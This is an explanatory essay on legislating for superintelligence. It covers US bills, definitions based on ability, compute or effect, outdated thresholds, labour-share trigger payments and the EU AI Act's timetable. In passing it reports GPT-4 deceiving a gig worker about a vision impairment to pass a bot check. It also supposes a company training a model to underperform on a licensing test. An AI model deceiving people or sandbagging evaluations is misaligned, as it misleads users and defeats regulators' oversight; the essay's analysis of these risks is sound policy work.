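Officials also have a reason to be too cautious. Newspapers blame a regulator when an approved drug injures a child, but seldom when a patient dies waiting for a drug to be approved. Reviewers of AI would face the same pressure. If they held back a model that could design new antibiotics, nobody could name the people it would have saved. The comparison is weaker for superintelligence, because a bad drug harms those who take it, while an uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone.

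Requiring developers to get approval could especially harm poorer countries. A developer that has published a model's weights can't take them back, so a careful regulator would have good reason to refuse permission to publish them. But without open models, a ministry in Kenya would depend on foreign companies for its AI. Kenyans would have no say in the regulator's decisions, because it would answer to American politicians.

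Some opponents of such laws would rather rely on existing ones. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, prefers to regulate uses of AI within each industry, and doubts that anyone can enforce a ban on self-improving AI without clearly defining the term. Under his approach, existing medical rules would cover an AI doctor. That would deal with many present harms, but no industry regulator is responsible for a laboratory that builds a superintelligence without releasing it.

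Others object mainly to having many different laws. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal law could help both consumers and industry, but only if it replaced state rules, because differing rules are costly and confusing. The bipartisan sponsors of the July FRONTIER Act also wanted uniform standards. That bill went to House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The revised version would not override stronger state laws, nor would MONITOR or the SAFE AI Act. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, has not formally joined the revised version. Representative Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Complying with several sets of rules is hardest for companies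 with few lawyers, so letting states set stronger protections could also favour large companies.

Rivalry between states is the most serious objection to such laws. Suppose American models are four times as capable as Chinese ones. If a law let American companies double their models' capabilities only once a year, while Chinese companies doubled theirs every six months, China would catch up in two years. Americans would have lost the benefits of faster progress and still faced the risk. The bill by Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence abroad. The United States could have some success, since it leads in AI computing power. But China might see export controls as an attempt to hold it back and become less willing to sign an agreement.

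### What the public wants

Most Americans favour restrictions, according to a survey of 2,000 US adults that the Future of Life Institute released with its Statement on Superintelligence. 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for a ban, and respondents could ask for proof of safety without having to consider what they might lose as a result.

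In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Respondents chose the rules by 80% to 9%, with majorities in both parties. In Pew Research Center results published in April 2025, 58% of people worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried more that it would go too far. In December 2026, Hashim and colleagues' publication, Transformer, reported a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown.

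These polls show broad support for caution, but they are much weaker evidence of support for any particular bill. Someone who wants safety rules may not want to imprison AI researchers, and data security is a more familiar worry than superintelligence. The questions were about speed and safety, so respondents could not say if they would accept the danger in exchange for a share of the profits. All four polls were of Americans, who are about 4% of the people a superintelligence would affect.

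## The difficulty of writing rules for a system not yet built

A legislature that shared the public's caution would still have to write a legal description of a system that nobody has seen. With a poor description, a ban might miss a dangerous system or cover a harmless one, and a sharing rule might never pay anyone. Lawmakers could describe the system more easily if they waited, but by then it might be much harder to regulate.

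### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, and by the time everyone sees the need, change has become slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. In the 1900s a British royal commission thought the worst problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads. Later generations knew about crashes, smog and traffic jams, but by then many people had bought homes they could reach only by car. Britain did not require drivers to wear seat belts until 1983.

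Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the dilemma. He advised governments to make decisions they could correct quickly and cheaply. That advice is hard to apply to superintelligence, because some mistakes might be impossible to correct.

Lawmakers may also have very little time between learning what to regulate and losing the ability to regulate it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could fit a century of technological progress into a few years. If that progress took four years, a bill that spent two years in Congress would be 50 years out of date by the standards of the past century.

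### Defining superintelligence by ability, computing power or effect

A law can define a dangerous system by what it can do, by how much computing power was used to train it, or by the effects it could have. Suppose a company trains an AI with 5 × 10^24 calculations. On a list of 100 kinds of mental work, the AI beats the best people at 60, equals them at 25 and does worse at 15. It can do most of the company's AI research without help, and the company keeps it for its own use.

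Sanders and Casar first described their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in a summary in early September 2026. It defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in many kinds of mental work, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The imagined system qualifies because it matches or beats people at 85 of the 100 tasks. The bill they introduced three weeks later is narrower. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, so AI that only matches people no longer counts. The imagined system still qualifies because it beats people at 60 of the tasks. It would not meet Bostrom's standard of "virtually all domains", or the standard in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*,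 which requires AI to be smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

Defining superintelligence by ability comes closest to what people fear, but whether a system meets the definition depends on who writes the list of tasks. Suppose a system beats people at 60 of 100 tasks and does 15 of the others badly. If an agency split each of those 15 into five smaller tasks, the system would beat people at only 60 of 160, or 37.5%. The law also has to specify whether the system must beat an average person or the best expert.

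Computing power is much easier to check, because a developer can count the calculations used in training. Stan reports that the temporary pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) sets the threshold for an "advanced" system at 10^26, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket. The imagined system is below both thresholds, even though it may be more capable than every model above them.

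The Sanders–Casar bill also has a definition by effect, covering AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A regulator can't safely test for that by letting the system try. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* objects that a law that waits for the outcome comes too late. The post argues instead for strict liability (liability without proof of intent) for building a system that reaches a risky earlier stage. It also calls for crisp thresholds, because companies will find ways around vague ones, and cites nuclear treaties that ban concrete steps towards a bomb as an example.

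Uranium is easier to regulate, though. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for one bomb, and better software does not reduce that amount.

According to Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Roman Yampolskiy has answered complaints about vague definitions by arguing that laws often cover categories whose boundaries require expert judgment. He adds that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. Courts decide whether a driver was careless without a numerical threshold, but they have thousands of earlier cases for comparison, and the first judge to rule on a superintelligence would have no such cases.

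| Definition | Does it cover the imagined system? |
|---|---|
| Better than people at virtually all, or all, mental work | No |
| Matches or beats people across a broad range of tasks | Yes |
| Beats people at most tasks | Yes, unless someone divides the tasks differently |
| Trained with at least 10^25 calculations | No |
| Could destroy or disempower humanity | Nobody knows |
| Can automate AI research | Probably |

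### Whether the ban would cover existing AI

The last row of the table comes from another part of the Sanders–Casar bill. Because waiting for a full superintelligence would be risky, the bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six it lists is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names others, including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

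Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that the ban would outlaw AI that companies already use. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the listed traits, including for internal use. The sponsors' press release described today's models as able to automate research and hack into computers, both of which are listed traits. The article adds that the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

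The charge is mostly right about the wording, but deception is a clearer example than research. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed might count as "greatly" accelerating research, but the estimate's uncertainty range goes down to 1.3 times. A court could also decide that a model automates research only if it does the whole job without people. In testing before its release in 2023, however, GPT-4 told a worker on an odd-jobs website that it had a vision impairment, so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. If the capacity to deceive is enough, the bill would have banned a model released three years before the bill was introduced.

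Sanders and Casar probably did not intend this. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. The bill also contains a temporary pause on advanced models, which would have little purpose if a permanent ban already covered most of them. American courts tend to read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour, so prosecutors might lose a case over an ordinary chatbot, but an engineer facing up to 20 years in prison would not want to rely on that.

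Some people who are otherwise sympathetic care whether a ban is a pause or permanent. Marcus, who told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent ban that only the United States adopts (*The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, 2026).

Congress could define the first trait more narrowly by banning, for example, AI that can, without help, complete a research project that would take ten experts six months. Companies would then know roughly which systems were banned, at least until projects of that size became routine.

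### Thresholds that go out of date

When the European Union's negotiators chose 10^25 calculations as the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk in December 2023, probably only one or two models were above it. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30. The threshold also misses more models of a given capability than it used to, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, performance that took 10^25 calculations in December 2023 would take about 4.4 × 10^23 three years later, less than a twentieth of the threshold.

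Raising a threshold based on training compute would release ordinary models from the rules but miss even more of the small, capable ones. Lowering it would do the reverse, so no single threshold solves both problems. Training compute is also an incomplete measure, because a company can make a model more effective by letting it compute for longer when it answers.

Test scores measure ability more directly, but can go out of date within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of reasoning tests, and humans could solve all of them when it launched. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that the best models scored under 1% in March. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

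Suppose a bill introduced in Congress in March had required a licence for any model that scored above 90% on a test. That score would have seemed far off, yet the bill might still have been in committee when a model reached it. Whether GPT-6.2 Astra needed a licence would have depended on which test setup counted. A company that wants customers has a reason to report the higher score, but one that wants to avoid a licence would insist on the standard setup, or might train its model to do badly on the test. A perfect score would not show that the model was superintelligent, because people can solve these tests too.

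### Economic figures that arrive late

Rules for sharing income need different measurements, and many of these are slow to appear. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its first estimate of the labour share about five weeks after a quarter ends and then revises it. Figures on who receives the income take much longer. The Congressional Budget Office did not publish its estimates of how household income was distributed in 2021 until September 2024. If superintelligence had begun to concentrate income in 2021, legislators relying on those estimates would have found out nearly three years later.

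Moving profits between countries also distorts the labour share. In 2015 Ireland's measured output jumped by about a quarter, largely because a few multinational companies moved valuable assets there on paper. If labour had received 50% of output beforehand and total wages had stayed the same, its share would have fallen to 40%. In the country that the profits leave, labour's measured share rises. If wages are 49 out of an output of 100 and companies book 3 of their profits abroad, the share rises from 49% to 50.5%.

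The labour share can also stay high while most workers fall behind. When an AI company pays its engineers in stock, the national accounts count much of this as labour income. Billions of dollars paid to a few thousand engineers would therefore raise the labour share and partly hide a fall in the share going to everyone else.

Some legislators want faster data. Sen. Blackburn's draft *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* would make certain companies and federal agencies report AI's effects on jobs, including layoffs, every quarter. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers were mainly hiring fewer young people, and companies don't have to report hires they never made. Employers may also not want to blame AI. New York added a checkbox about automation to its layoff notices in March 2025, and by that summer no employer had ticked it.

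### Systems that stay inside the company

The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* describes a company whose internal model outperforms its top researchers at improving AI. The company would have a strong incentive to let the model take over the research, and it wouldn't need to sell access to the model first. A regulator might therefore not know that the model exists.

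Most existing law is weak on internal use. The preamble to the EU AI Act exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for other people or affect anyone's rights. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from internal use, but the state would be relying on the companies' own work. The Sanders–Casar ban and the SAFE AI Act would both cover internal use, so they would need some way to detect it.

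Large data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors could look for the hardware, but seeing what the chips are doing is much harder. A million chips that each did 400 trillion useful calculations a second could complete the imagined system's training in about three and a half hours, and reach 10^26 calculations in under three days. A company that normally used those chips to serve customers could run the training overnight, when demand was low. Inspectors would need continuous records from the chips, or employees willing to report the project. Employees would be less useful as informants if AI took over the research and fewer people knew about it.

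### A payment that starts when the labour share falls

Legislators who don't know how AI will develop can now pass a trigger rule, which takes effect only if a specified measurement crosses a set level. Those who think AI will remain a normal technology can vote for the rule, expecting that it will never take effect.

Suppose Congress decides that whenever the labour share of business output is below 50%, a tax on capital income will make up the difference, and the government will divide the money equally among all residents. If s is the labour share, the required tax rate is

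(0.5 − s) / (1 − s).

With business output of $24 trillion a year and 340 million residents, the rule would work as follows.

| Labour share | Tax on capital income | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 0% | $0 |
| 48% | 3.8% | $1,400 |
| 40% | 16.7% | $7,100 |
| 20% | 37.5% | $21,200 |

If output doubled, the payments would double at the same tax rates. The payment also starts small, which is better than paying everyone $5,000 as soon as the share falls below 50%. Under that rule, a revision of a tenth of a point could decide whether people got $5,000 or nothing.

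The delay is a bigger problem. The labour share was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026. If it kept falling by half a point a quarter, close to its pace in the first half of that year, it would drop below 50% in early 2028. Congress would probably use a four-quarter average, so that one unusual quarter could not trigger the payments. That average would fall below 50% in the second quarter of 2028, and the Bureau would publish the figure in August. If the Treasury needed until January 2029 to begin, the latest average would by then be 49.45%, and people would receive about $390 a year. They should be receiving about $1,620, because the actual labour share would be 47.7%. If the labour share collapsed suddenly, the gap would be much larger.

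Triggers can also give false alarms. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending people money automatically when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rose at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. The rule had an excellent record of identifying past recessions, but in the summer of 2024 unemployment reached that threshold and no recession followed. A labour-share trigger could give a similar false alarm when oil prices rise faster than pay. Under the sliding scale that error would be fairly cheap, because people would get a modest payment they didn't need and then the payments would stop.

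Other triggers have failed because they compared the present with the recent past. American states can pay unemployment benefits for longer when their unemployment rate is high, but one of the tests requires the rate to be well above its level in the previous two years. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that some states were about to fail this test while many people were still out of work. In 2010 Congress let states compare the rate with its level three years earlier. A fixed threshold of 50% avoids this problem. A rule that paid out only while the labour share was falling would stop paying once the share reached its lowest point.

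Finally, Congress can cancel a trigger just as it is about to take effect. Under a 1997 law, Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, had to cut doctors' fees whenever spending grew faster than a formula allowed. Congress overrode the cuts 17 times between 2003 and 2014 and abolished the formula in 2015. Doctors were well organised and had a lot to lose, and the same would be true of the owners of AI. A trigger written into a constitution would be harder to cancel, but very few countries could pass one in time.

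### Inequality insurance

An article in Gulf Times, *The AI age requires inequality insurance*, proposes a similar rule based on the incomes of the rich. The government would set taxes on the top 1% each year so that their share of after-tax income never rose above its present level. The tax would accompany regulation of AI and compensate people if that regulation failed.

If the top 1% receive a share p of income before tax, and the law wants to leave them with a share s after giving the revenue to everyone else, the average tax rate on them has to be

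1 − s/p.

Leaving them 20% of income would require a tax of 20% if their pre-tax share rose to 25%, 50% if it rose to 40%, and 80% if they received all income. The article works through the last case and points out that even an 80% tax would only restore today's distribution before tax. Paying for government and restoring today's distribution after tax would require a higher rate.

Because such high rates could discourage work, the insurance might have to be partial in a catastrophe, according to the article, like a policy with a deductible. For example, the law might undo only half of any increase. If the top 1%'s share of income rose from 20% to 60%, the law would bring it down to 40%, which requires a tax of 33% instead of 67%. In an automated economy, though, the rich would live mostly on income from capital, so high rates would do more harm by discouraging investment or driving profits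 abroad than by discouraging the rich from working.

Measuring their income would also be difficult. Tax authorities generally do not count a rise in the value of shares as income until the owner sells. A founder whose shares gained $100 billion could borrow against them to buy newspapers or fund election campaigns, and the gain would not count as income under the insurance. To include such gains, the law would have to tax them every year, which requires someone to value private companies.

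The article predicts that later governments would find it politically hard to cut benefits that many people were receiving. But insurance pays nothing until the disaster happens, so at first there would be no recipients to defend it. Legislators could pay everyone a small dividend from the beginning, as Alaska did within a few years of starting its fund. The rule would then cost money immediately, which would make it less appealing to people who doubt that AI will change much.

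### Leaving the details to an agency

Congress could let an agency set the threshold and change it as AI improves. The Sanders bill for a public fund does this by having the Treasury adjust its computing threshold every year. Hawley and Blumenthal's more cautious bill would let the energy secretary write a new definition of an advanced system, but Congress would have to approve it, according to Congress Docket. This would stop an official from banning a technology by redefining it. It would also leave the old definition in force whenever Congress was deadlocked, which is when an agency's help would be most useful.

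The courts are another obstacle in the United States. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. If Congress banned "superintelligence" without defining it, an agency could not count on judges to accept its definition. Congress can still explicitly let an agency decide, and would be wise to, because the Court has also become reluctant to let agencies settle questions of great economic importance without clear permission.

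An agency needs experts as well as legal power, but AI companies can pay them far more than a government does. A president who dislikes the rules can leave posts empty or appoint people from the industry. Some governments would rather not create such agencies. Forkast reports that all members of the G20 group of large economies endorsed principles in September 2026 that advise against new regulatory bodies for AI and favour existing rules for each sector. Like Lorica's approach, this would leave nobody responsible for a superintelligence that a laboratory kept to itself.

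### Expiry dates and reviews

An expiry date forces legislators to look at a rule again. This would suit technical definitions, which are almost certain to be wrong eventually. It's a worse idea for the promise to share the gains, because opponents can end an expiring law just by preventing a new vote. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and it has never renewed the ban, which lapsed in 2004. If a tax on the owners of superintelligence lapsed after ten years, those owners might by then be rich enough to block its renewal.

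Legislators could make the obligation to share a certain percentage last until repealed, but require a new list of the companies and machines it covers every two years. If Congress failed to agree on a new list, the old one would stay in force until it did, so a deadlock could not end the payments.

Other laws would end with an event. The Sanders–Casar pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, Stan reports. A president could therefore extend the pause by refusing to hire staff, or end it by hiring quickly and approving weak rules. In March 2026 Sanders also introduced a U.S. Senate bill to stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes legislation that safeguards the public from AI. People would probably disagree about whether a later law protected the public well enough to end the moratorium.

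Scheduled reviews are safer than expiry dates because the law stays in force during the review, but a review can end in a report that nobody acts on. The interval between reviews also has to suit the technology. Four years is reasonable for building codes, but in that time AI could go from being unable to do a researcher's job to doing all of it.

### How the EU AI Act coped

The European Union's AI Act tested most of these remedies. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes it as the first comprehensive legal framework written specifically for AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. The proposal sorted AI by its intended purpose. It banned a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants. For chatbots, it mostly required only that users be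 told they were talking to a machine.

A model that can write poems, screen applicants and help with chemistry has no single intended purpose, so it did not fit this scheme. Member states were already discussing general-purpose AI by late 2021. But the position they adopted on 6 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT appeared, left the Commission to decide later how the requirements would apply to such systems. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for specific duties on developers. That November, France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead, partly because they worried about European start-ups. In December, after three days of talks, negotiators reached a deal that included the 10^25 threshold.

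The Act includes rules for general-purpose models because the technology changed before the negotiations ended. If legislators had finished in early 2022, the law would have barely covered the most important AI products of the following years, and they would have had to reopen it. This somewhat supports waiting, but legislators could add the new rules quickly in 2023 only because they already had a bill and people who understood it.

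To keep up with new systems, the Commission can change the Act's computing threshold without a new law, though the threshold is still 10^25, three years after negotiators chose it. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is not dangerous. The Commission can also place a less heavily trained model under the stricter rules because of its abilities or number of users. The imagined system could therefore come under those rules, but only if it reached the market and the Commission knew what it could do.

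The timetable has held up less well. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its bans began to apply on schedule in February 2025. A code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply was due in May 2025 and came out in July, just before those developers' duties began. The high-risk rules were supposed to start in August 2026, but they depended on detailed technical standards, and the organisations writing those standards fell badly behind schedule. The Commission also missed its own deadline of February 2026 for guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

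In November 2025 the Commission proposed that most high-risk rules begin six months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2027. For AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices, the latest date would be August 2028. Companies would not have had to comply with standards that did not exist, but they could not have known when to prepare, and the Commission would have controlled the start date. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to drop the confirmation step and start the rules on the latest dates. Someone rejected by biased hiring software in 2027 may therefore lack protections that the Commission first proposed in 2021.

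The parts of the law that named a forbidden practice or a number took effect roughly on time, while the parts that left the hard details to experts were delayed by 16 months, or by a year for some products. This counts against relying on delegation to keep a law up to date, since the experts were late even for hiring software and medical devices, which already existed.
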